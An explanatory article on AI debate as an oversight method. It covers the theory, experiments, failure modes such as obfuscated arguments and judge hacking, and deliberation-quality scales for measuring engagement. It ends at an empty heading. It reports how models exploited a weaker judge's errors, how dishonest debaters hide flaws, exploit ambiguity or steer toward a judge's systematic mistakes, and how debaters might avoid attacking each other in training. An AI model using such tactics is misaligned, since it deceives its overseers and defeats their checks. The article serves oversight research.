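# Measuring genuine engagement in AI debate used for oversight

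## AI debate as an oversight method and what engagement means

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the argument and decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. The debater that wins the verdict gets the reward. Researchers have since tried debate with humans, with ordinary language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and with models trained to win debates.

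Debate is promising as an oversight method largely because each side has to respond to the other's arguments. A transcript can look as if this is happening when it is not. Language models easily produce phrases like "my opponent overlooks", and a speech full of them may still be the speech the model would have given without an opponent. Measuring the difference starts with defining "engagement", which people use to mean at least three different things.

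### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

Developers shape current AI systems largely by scoring their outputs. A person, or a model standing in for one, rates an output, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad.

Irving and colleagues described levels of difficulty in supervising an AI system. On the easiest tasks, a human can show the system what to do, and the system copies it. On harder tasks, the human cannot do the task but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the human to notice. One could train a system to point out these flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong in ways the human cannot notice, and criticism of that criticism may have the same problem. Debate continues this process, with the systems attacking each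 other's statements until they reach one that the human can judge.

The harder levels have since come closer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of debate, describes the full output of an autonomous AI agent as very difficult to judge directly, even for an expert. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers will use one generation of models to judge the next. They trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model approved its solutions. Approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. Adding a critic that argued against the solutions kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

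In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state an answer, and the answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the original example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of argument down to something the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant to holidays, such as beaches and temperatures. A debater can win by exposing one flaw in the other's case.

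In this example, every statement after the openings is clearly a reply, because it makes sense only as an answer to the one before it. When language models give free-form speeches, they may not answer each other at all. Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and it is hard to see how that helps if the debaters don't refute each other's lies.

### Four arrangements that go by similar names

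Most proposals for oversight by debate use judged debate, in which two debaters address a judge. Experimenters usually take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign a debater to each. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined an open version, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposes it.

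How much debate helps seems to depend on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate raised people's accuracy on questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

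In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer, another assesses it, and the judge rules on the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree, so a critic that checks a solution and finds nothing wrong is doing its job. The Gemini experiment also used this form, instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that mattered, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Counting objections would probably make a critic given the second instruction look more engaged, even if it was not.

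Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, the wrong one half of the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human ratings, where the rater hears only from the system under review. With human experts, human judges reached the correct verdict 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. Because a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is a rather easy baseline to beat, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI often has this structure already, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

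In collaborative debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a vote or consensus determines the result. Unlike in debate used for oversight, the models don't have to persuade a judge. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, for instance, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions and took the majority answer.

Most studies of engagement between models concern collaborative debate, while most claims about oversight concern judged debate. Collaborative debate works when a model drops a wrong answer after reading a good argument, but a debater that does this in front of a judge has conceded. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues have Alice lose if she answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", because Bali was already a sufficient reply to her first answer, Alaska. Training to win may also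 reward a debater for dodging an awkward point, which collaborative debate does not normally do. The rates that collaborative studies report are therefore weak evidence about judged debate, though their experimental designs carry over better.

### Turn order

Debaters can answer only what they have read, which depends on the order of turns. In simultaneous rounds, both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In sequential rounds, the second debater also sees what the first has just written and can answer it immediately. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns.

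The debate format limits how much engagement a transcript can contain. In a single simultaneous round, neither debater can answer the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), each debater gave two speeches, both simultaneous with the opponent's, so only the second speeches could contain replies and nobody could answer new arguments made in them. In the shortest format of the Gemini experiment, the proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it and the judge rules. A longer format adds a rebuttal, in which the proposer can answer the attack. A fair rate of unanswered arguments has to exclude those that nobody had a chance to answer. Short speeches can also limit engagement. Critiques and rebuttals in the Gemini experiment ran to 150 words at most, and the researchers worried that this kept the critic from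 explaining its points properly.

Speaking second may be an advantage, since the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 questions without an agreed right answer, many of them moral dilemmas. In sequential debates, their AI judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the turn orders. Both results can be right, because favouring the second speaker raises accuracy when that speaker has the right answer and lowers it otherwise, so much of the effect could cancel out over many debates.

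Turn order might also change how often speakers refer to each other, but the evidence is weak. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three fairly small models discuss economic events collaboratively and counted the turns that contained both another agent's name and one of four words such as "disagree". The share of such turns was 3.8 percentage points higher when agents could see the current round than when they saw only the previous one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

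### Three senses of engagement

Suppose two AIs debate whether a letter dated 1862, which a museum wants to buy, is genuine. They give their opening arguments at the same time. Debater A argues that the letter is genuine because the paper is right for the 1860s and the printed letterhead names Milbrook, the town where the supposed author lived. Debater B argues that it is a forgery because the town took the name Milbrook only in 1871.

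A replies that B's point about the town's name is interesting but does not outweigh the evidence of the paper, and then repeats the opening. This reply addresses B's argument, but A would have written much the same speech against any objection, changing only the words that name it. The judge then decides from the paper alone.

A's second speech might instead mention neither B nor the town. Because of what B wrote, A no longer cites the letterhead and relies on the signature. B's argument has therefore influenced A, even though the speech contains no reply to it. If the judge again decides from the paper, the dispute over the name has not affected the verdict.

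The rules might instead allow only one round, so that neither debater reads the other's opening, replies to it, or adjusts its own argument. The judge can still compare the two openings, see that a letterhead with that name cannot date from 1862, and rule for B based on a conflict that neither debater addressed.

Reciprocity means that a turn visibly replies to another speaker. A reader can check this from the text, as coders do with schemes for human discussion such as the Discourse Quality Index. Responsiveness means that the other side's argument changed what the speaker then said or believed. A reader can't establish this from the transcript alone, because the speaker might have made the same change without hearing the argument. Judging responsiveness therefore requires an estimate of what the speaker would have written otherwise, and guessing is risky. Hao and colleagues found that,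 on questions where their five models disagreed, 37% of individual answers changed when a model merely reconsidered without seeing the others' answers.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), a study of small committees of models discussing 50 opinion questions, reports the opposite pattern, in which models voice plenty of disagreement but rarely change position. Under friendly instructions, between 71% and 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, depending on the committee, compared with between 10% and 19% under instructions to stress-test positions. A separate model that read only the arguments and replies mostly confirmed these labels, so the tone of the text did change. Over whole debates, however, members ended on the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons.

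Whether the judge uses the debaters' rebuttals is a separate question. Arnesen and colleagues tested a setup close to the one-round version of the museum case, called double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both. Judges were right 75% of the time with double consultancy, 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. Double consultancy therefore achieved seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained over a single consultant. The researchers suggested that either the debaters were not refuting each other meaningfully or the judge got nothing from reading the refutations. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

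Other studies provide evidence of both failures. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) lists "lack of clash" among the causes of wrong verdicts, meaning that the debater with the correct answer did not respond adequately to its opponent. Elasky and colleagues found that in two of their five model pairings, judges checked far less for themselves once the transcript included a critic, and summarised the critic's objection as testimony when they could have tested it.

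### Debaters with assigned sides

Position changes are a poor sign of whether an argument affected a debater with an assigned side, because the rules require the debater to hold its position whatever it reads. The proposer and critic in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues choose their own positions but may not switch partway through, so their rate of position change is also zero by design.

Arguing against its own view does not seem to make a model less combative. In a 2025 study, Carro and colleagues recorded which side of each question a model favoured, then had it argue for both sides. Another language model compared pairs of arguments and tended to judge those that went against the debater's own view clearer, more relevant and more aggressive towards the opponent. But the same debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. The rater saw single arguments,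 not whole debates, so its judgements are evidence of little beyond how the text reads.

Models do not always keep to the side they are assigned. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tracked each model's stance with a questionnaire that the model answered after every turn. A GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal grew more supportive of it during the conversation, while Grok, assigned to support it, stayed strongly supportive throughout. The other side's arguments may have persuaded the GPT model, or it may just have lost track of its instructions, and Grok's steadiness is just as hard to interpret.

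Such a debater can only show responsiveness in other ways, for example by giving up a claim or bringing evidence in response to an objection. In the dispute over the letter, A could fully answer B's argument by producing an 1859 newspaper that already calls the town Milbrook, and still end the debate with the position it started with.

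## Why debate fails as oversight when arguments go unanswered

The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie comes from Irving and colleagues. They assume a judge who cannot check a long argument but can check any single step of it. If an answer is false, the argument for it must go wrong at some step. An equally capable opponent can find that step and point it out, so the judge has to check only that one. A debater that expects this does better by giving a true answer.

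All of this depends on the opponent attacking the right step and on the speaker having to defend it.

### Finding one false step in twenty

Suppose a debater argues in 20 steps that an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. The conclusion needs every step, and step 13 is false because it uses the strength of the wrong grade of steel. The judge has time to check only one step. A judge who picks a step at random finds the fault 1 time in 20. If a critic names step 13, the judge finds the fault every time. If the critic objects to step 4, which is sound, and the judge checks that instead, the judge never finds the fault and would have done better with no critic.

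Reaching the false step in a longer argument can take many exchanges. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a very large range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a million, this takes about 20 rounds. If Bob once picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, the rest of the debate concerns numbers on which Alice is telling the truth, so the judge's test doesn't expose the false total.

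The mathematical version shows what a poor reply costs. Take a debate with one statement from each side, and let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge accepts Alice's answer to question q after reading Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. The answer deserves to win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if Alice has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. The judge sees only one reply. If Bob always finds the best one, surviving it is as good as surviving them all. If Bob's reply is weak, the judge learns only that Alice's statement survived a weak reply.

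More rounds add more alternating terms to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that this lets a judge with only polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size) settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy for what real systems might do.

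They also ran a small experiment without language. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about which digit an image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. Its accuracy with the debaters' pixels fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and so could change its answer during the game.

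The judge may not have improved for the reason the theory gives. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* repeated the experiment with tougher comparisons. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the consultant grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts over many random sets of pixels, which suggests that the opponent mainly made the judge harder to exploit and did little to lead it to a decisive point. The evidence from language models is also mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge, but in the double-consultancy test by Arnesen and colleagues, judges did almost as well without rebuttals as with them.

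### How the exchange can go wrong

A debater can engage properly without replying to every argument. Competitive human debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered, but Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough, because this keeps debates short. If an argument has 19 sound steps and one false one, a critic that attacks only the false step gives the judge everything needed. The share of arguments that receive a reply is therefore a poor measure of engagement by itself.

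The simplest failure is that nobody attacks the false step, and the judge accepts a false answer. This can be worse than having no critic. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 in which the judge was to treat any claim both sides agreed on as true. Under that rule, a judge who might otherwise have found the faulty step by luck has no reason to look at it.

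A false step can go unanswered because the critic doesn't notice it or spends the turn on something else. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters trained until they were honest might lose the ability to spot lies, so one of them could go back to lying and win for a while. A false step can also go unanswered because the judge ends the debate too early. Michael and colleagues found that this was a central cause of wrong verdicts by human judges, some of whom stopped after a single round and others just after changing their minds. They suggested making judges wait for at least one more round.

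A debater can also refuse to defend the step under attack. In the 2019 debates, people argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Debaters with the wrong answer ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Often both sides repeated their best argument in slightly different words. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable.

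Conceding too early can lead the judge to accept a false answer. For example, the bridge critic might name step 13, hear that an engineer has tested the steel, and withdraw without asking to see the test. It can also lead the judge to reject a true answer, if a debater with a sound calculation gives in to a mistaken objection. Under the rules of the 2019 debates, an objection that a debater conceded became part of that debater's own argument, so a mistaken concession weakened the debater's case. But withdrawing a bad objection helps the judge, so a count of concessions is of little use without knowing which objections were right.

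Sometimes a critic misreads its opponent's argument, paraphrases it loosely or invents a quotation, and so attacks something the opponent never said. Suppose the critic says that the calculation ignores the bridge's own weight, although step 2 includes it. A judge who doesn't check such criticisms may reject a sound argument. If the debater quotes step 2 in reply, the judge may decide that the critic has no case and stop looking for other faults, including the real one in step 13.

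Quibbling is harder to detect because the objection is correct. Step 4 might round 11.96 to 12, which doesn't affect whether the bridge holds. Since one flaw is enough to win, a debater has reason to offer any flaw it can find. A judge who doesn't ask whether the flaw affects the conclusion will reject true answers, and one who uses the only check on the rounding will miss the problem with the steel. Irving and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Debaters would state how confident they are in each point, and opponents could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated that confidence.

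Finally, both debaters may share a false belief. If neither doubts the grade of steel, they will never argue about it, and the judge will accept the answer. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model for both sides so that neither is too strong for the other, but two copies of a model also share its blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. Measures of engagement cannot detect this kind of error, because the debaters may answer each other well on everything else.

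### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues first tried a stricter format to stop debaters from evading questions. Each side stated a few short claims and objected to the other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the judge had to decide only a narrow point. Debaters with the wrong answer then began to exploit ambiguous wording.

In one example, a debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Objections narrow the dispute to whether there are 5 primes up to 10, and then to whether 2 of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 in the lower half. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can use the first meaning when the opponent disputes the count and the second when the opponent disputes the addition, and a judge who reads only a few hundred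 characters may not notice the switch.

Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot pick the meaning that avoids the attack. If copies give the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Copying a language model this way only requires rerunning it on the transcript up to that point. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested questioning a teammate who reads only the earlier part of the debate.

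Cross-examination looked promising in several practice cases, but no accuracy figures were reported for it. It forces debaters to say what they mean, which makes a false step easier to attack once someone has found it, but it does not help an opponent who has no idea where the false step is.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose the bridge critic has correctly calculated that the bridge will collapse, but cannot tell which of the debater's 20 steps is wrong. It can truthfully say that one of them must be, and that each step has a 5% chance of being wrong. When the judge checks a step, it will turn out to be correct 19 times out of 20. The critic's answer is honest and relevant, but the judge is still no better off than when choosing at random. Telling judges to believe such critics would not solve the problem, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, correct argument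 by claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for its author. One simplified example asks whether RSA-2048, an enormous number from a cryptography challenge, has any prime factors. The honest debater shows with a reliable test that it does. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, because no prime factor is smaller than some number X and none is larger. At least one of these two claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number.

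Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because an opponent could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a related claim A that it thinks is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true claim can't imply a false one. The debater then splits each claim in the same way. There are four claims after two rounds, 32 after five, and 1,024 after ten. In each case only one is false, and the debater never has to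 know which.

Honest debaters cannot always avoid long arguments either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's route to an answer may be short even when the version a human could check is too long to write out. The PSPACE result does not rule out the problem, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this problem and concluded that debate could be relied on only for arguments small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn them. Their evidence came from a small group of people arguing about physics, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Still, it shows that engagement does not guarantee a correct verdict. Both sides in such a debate could address each other's claims in every turn, and the transcript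 might score very well for engagement, while the judge had little basis for a decision.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a response called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability seems furthest off, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check. The estimator is rewarded for accurate probabilities, and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones.

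In the bridge example, the estimator could give each of the 20 steps a 95% chance of being true. This fits its belief that one of them is false, since a 5% chance of error on each of 20 steps adds up to one expected error. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't pick out a step on which the estimator is reliably wrong, so it gains nothing from having hidden the flaw.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) sets out the conditions for these guarantees. One of them, stability, requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the verdict on the larger one. The bridge argument is not stable. For any single step, a 95% chance of being true is hard to tell apart from 100%, but if every step had a 95% chance and the steps were independent, the conclusion would have only a 36% chance. An honest debater would need a more stable argument,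 perhaps one based on several separate load tests. The protocol therefore makes it harder for obfuscated arguments to win, but it may also keep true answers from winning when they rest on one long chain of reasoning.

Guan and Hou also trained models to play the two roles, on questions about long reading passages. The models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. Guan and Hou attributed this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn in training, and argued that small scale was not the whole explanation. But they started from a model with only one billion parameters, which had trouble following the rules. Some seemingly perfect scores before training came from rounds in which the estimator had not given a valid probability. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what larger models would do.

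The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists cross-examination and prover-estimator debate among the protocols that are still insufficient in some way, and has asked researchers to improve on them.

### What a safety case would need from the debaters

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) for an AI that does alignment research inside the company that built it. They make four main claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Training continues during use to keep the system honest.

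The first two claims depend on how well the debaters answer each other. If a system wins without finding its opponent's false steps, its skill at debate is weak evidence of its honesty. Win rates can't show whether debaters are missing these errors, because a model that debates a copy of itself wins about half the time no matter how badly both copies argue. Evaluators would also need to know whether either side could win more often by arguing differently, for example by pointing out flaws that both now ignore.

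In a post about the case, Buhl and colleagues list a guarantee against exploration hacking among their main assumptions. Exploration hacking occurs when debaters avoid trying certain strategies during training and so never learn them. For example, two copies of a model might never attack each other's weak points. Buhl and colleagues also assume that someone will solve the obfuscated arguments problem and that the human input is good enough.

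### Judges with predictable errors

Even ideal debaters need a judge who can settle the final point. Irving and colleagues considered what would happen if one debater, Alice, opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. Her opponent, Bob, might refute it perfectly and still lose.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Systematic errors are easier to exploit than random ones. Suppose a judge decides 90% of single steps correctly. If its mistakes are random, a liar who narrows the dispute to one step wins about 1 time in 10. If the judge always makes the same mistake, such as trusting any figure with a unit attached, a liar who has learned this can steer every debate towards such a figure. The judge's average accuracy then matters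 less than its accuracy on the claims that a debater can choose to end on.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries might reduce the risk if their members are different enough. Three judges who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes would reach a correct majority 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90%. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models decide whether answers are correct. Its best three-model jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

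Carro and colleagues had juries of AI judges decide debates and told about half of the judges to start from a false belief about the general topic. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 18% of the time. Discussion did help seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These panels varied both at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

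## Deliberative quality measures built for human discussion

Political scientists had a similar problem long before AI debate. Members of a parliament can talk for hours without answering each other, and noticing this takes a close reading of the transcript. To measure whether speakers answer each other, researchers wrote scales that trained readers, called coders, apply to each speech in a transcript. Some researchers now use these scales on AI debates, with a language model as the coder.

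### Why people should answer each other's reasons

Many of these scales draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences without being forced to. They have to reach agreement by giving reasons and criticizing each other's. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derives several rules from this. Anyone competent may take part and raise any claim. Speakers should justify what they assert, consider the common good, respect other people and their arguments, look for solutions everyone can accept, and mean what they say.

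The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson were more concerned with people who keep disagreeing. They thought such people should still take a favourable attitude to their opponents and deal with them constructively. Their situation is closer to judged debate, where nobody expects the two sides to agree at the end.

On both views, people owe each other reasons, and someone who hears a serious objection has a duty to answer it. In politics, this is part of treating other people as equals. An AI debater probably has no such duty to its opponent, but the judge still needs the answer.

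### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues turned all of these rules except sincerity into the Discourse Quality Index. Coders check each speech for a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. If they find one, they score the speech in seven categories.

| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
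| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one reason with a complete link; 3: at least two such reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the worst-off |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neither positive nor negative remarks; 2: at least one positive remark |
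| Respect for others' demands | The same three levels |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: acknowledges but disparages them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to some other debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits this one |

A speech can receive several scores for the content of its justification, because speakers often appeal both to a group and to the common good.

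Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. One member scored 0 for justification after asking the government to keep supporting a programme for women without giving a reason. Another suggested that parents who didn't have to provide receipts could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines, but scored 1 because they gave no argument or evidence that parents would do so. A third scored 2 for arguing that separate taxation for men and women would help abused women find the courage to leave home. A fourth gave three full reasons for family-friendly employment policies and scored 3.

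The member who spoke about taxation offered no evidence that taxes have this effect. A score of 2 means only that the speaker connected the proposal to a benefit. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs explain in a chapter of *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, 2022) that coders look only at how the argument fits together because people in politics rarely agree on what makes a reason good. This is a serious limitation for oversight, where the question usually has a right answer, because a debater can reach the top score with two well-built arguments for something false.

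### Scoring replies to counterarguments

The category closest to engagement is respect for counterarguments. Coders first decide whether someone has raised a counterargument or the speaker anticipates one. They then decide whether the speaker ignores it and, if not, score the tone of the response. One negative remark brings the score down to 1, unless the speaker also says something positive, in which case it is 3. Multiple counterarguments share one score, so it can't show which of them the speaker skipped.

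The Commons debate had an example of each score, including 0. Jane Griffiths had accused past Conservative governments of treating whole groups with contempt. Robert Syms asked whether women weren't in a better position than ever. Griffiths replied that if Syms saw reason for complacency, she did not agree. The coders gave her reply 0 because, although it sounds like an answer, it does not address the claim that women's position had improved.

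When Barbara Follett told Michael Fabricant that positive discrimination was already illegal, he retorted that she would know, since her own party had broken the law with its women-only shortlists. His reply scored 1. Teresa Gorman answered an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says" and scored 2. Harriet Harman, the minister who opened the debate, scored 3 for calling a concern about pensions an important issue and saying that a review was discussing it with actuaries.

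Gorman and Harman both scored higher than Fabricant, although they answered nothing and Fabricant at least took up what Follett had said and used it against her. This order makes sense for measuring respect, which was the category's purpose. For measuring engagement, the useful distinction is between 0 and every other score, but even that is blurred, because Gorman's reply had no more substance than Griffiths's.

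Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs admit that the category is not precise enough to show how speakers listen and respond to each other. They describe two later additions. Pedrini and colleagues recorded whether speakers referred directly to other participants and their arguments. Himmelroos and Christensen recorded whether speakers considered a counterargument within their own reasoning or weighed different arguments against each other. The second addition would flag Gorman's reply, which mentions an objection but does nothing with it.

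### Reciprocity in online discussion

Researchers of internet forums were more interested in whether people were talking to each other at all. For *In Search of Online Deliberation* (2003), Graham and Witschge coded political discussions on UK Online, a public forum. They sorted messages into those that opened a discussion, responses to earlier messages and off-topic messages, then checked whether each gave reasons. They pictured a discussion as a network of participants linked by messages.

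A network of this sort shows who replied to whom, but a reply may change the subject. In *Different Dimensions of Communicative Exchanges in Online Political Talk*, Choucair and Maia (2024) therefore distinguish these reply links, which they call structural reciprocity, from behavioural and discursive reciprocity. Behavioural reciprocity means acting like someone who is listening, for instance by asking questions. Discursive reciprocity means taking up the content of what others argued. They point out that people can seem interested in each other while ignoring the substance of what was said. In AI debate, the format often makes debaters reply to each other, and language models are good at sounding attentive, so the main doubt is whether they take up the content of each other's arguments.

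In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) coded 23 online groups of Pittsburgh residents discussing what to do about the city's half-empty schools. The scheme covers six elements: reasoned opinions, the sources people cite, disagreement, equal participation, staying on topic, and engagement. To measure engagement, coders noted whether each turn started a new topic, responded to an earlier speaker, responded to the moderator, or continued the speaker's own earlier thought. They also looked for genuine questions and for remarks about the discussion itself, such as attempts to clarify what someone meant.

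Participants responded to an earlier speaker in 83% of turns and continued their own earlier thought in only 1%. Stromer-Galley concluded that they were engaged. But the codebook also counts a turn as a response if it is merely on a topic someone has already discussed. Stricter signs of engagement were much rarer. Of the thoughts that came with any support, about 6% used something another participant had said as that support. Participants tried to clarify someone else's meaning four times in more than 6,000 thoughts. In an AI debate about a single question, nearly every turn after the openings would count as a response, so turn types would be a very weak measure of engagement.

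### Three replies coded by hand

Suppose that in the dispute over the letter dated 1862, debater A says the museum should buy it. Debater B says it should not, because the printed letterhead names Milbrook and the town took that name only in 1871. A might reply in three ways.

In the first version, A says, "My opponent seems to think that no old letter can be trusted, and I disagree. The paper contains no wood pulp, as one would expect in 1862, so the letter is probably genuine and worth buying. The museum also owns nothing else by this author, so the purchase would fill a gap in its collection." A gives two reasons and links both to the purchase, which earns 3 for justification. But B never said that old letters can't be trusted, and A doesn't mention the name of the town, so the speech scores 0 for counterarguments, as Griffiths's reply did.

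The second version keeps both reasons but opens with "My opponent raises an important point about the letterhead, which the museum's experts are looking into." This is almost what Harman said about pensions. Coders who follow that example would give it 3 for counterarguments as well.

The third version is shorter: "That objection is careless. A newspaper from 1859 already calls the town Milbrook, so the letterhead is no reason to turn the letter down." It scores 2 for justification because it gives one complete reason, but only 1 for counterarguments because A calls the objection careless.

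| A's reply | Justification | Counterarguments | Turn type | Deals with the town's name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates the objection | 3 | 0 | Response | No |
| Praises the objection | 3 | 3 | Response | No |
| Cites the newspaper | 2 | 1 | Response | Yes |

Adding the two scores gives 3 points to the reply that answers B, 3 to the reply that misstates the objection, and 6 to the reply that praises it. Including participation and constructive politics wouldn't change this ranking, because all three replies would receive the same scores on those measures. A developer who rewarded debaters for a high total might teach them to compliment their opponents.

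A better code would require the reply to identify the specific claim and give a reason why that claim is false or doesn't matter. Only the third version passes this test. Even so, passing would show reciprocity but not responsiveness, because A might have planned to cite the newspaper before reading B's objection.

### Agreement between coders

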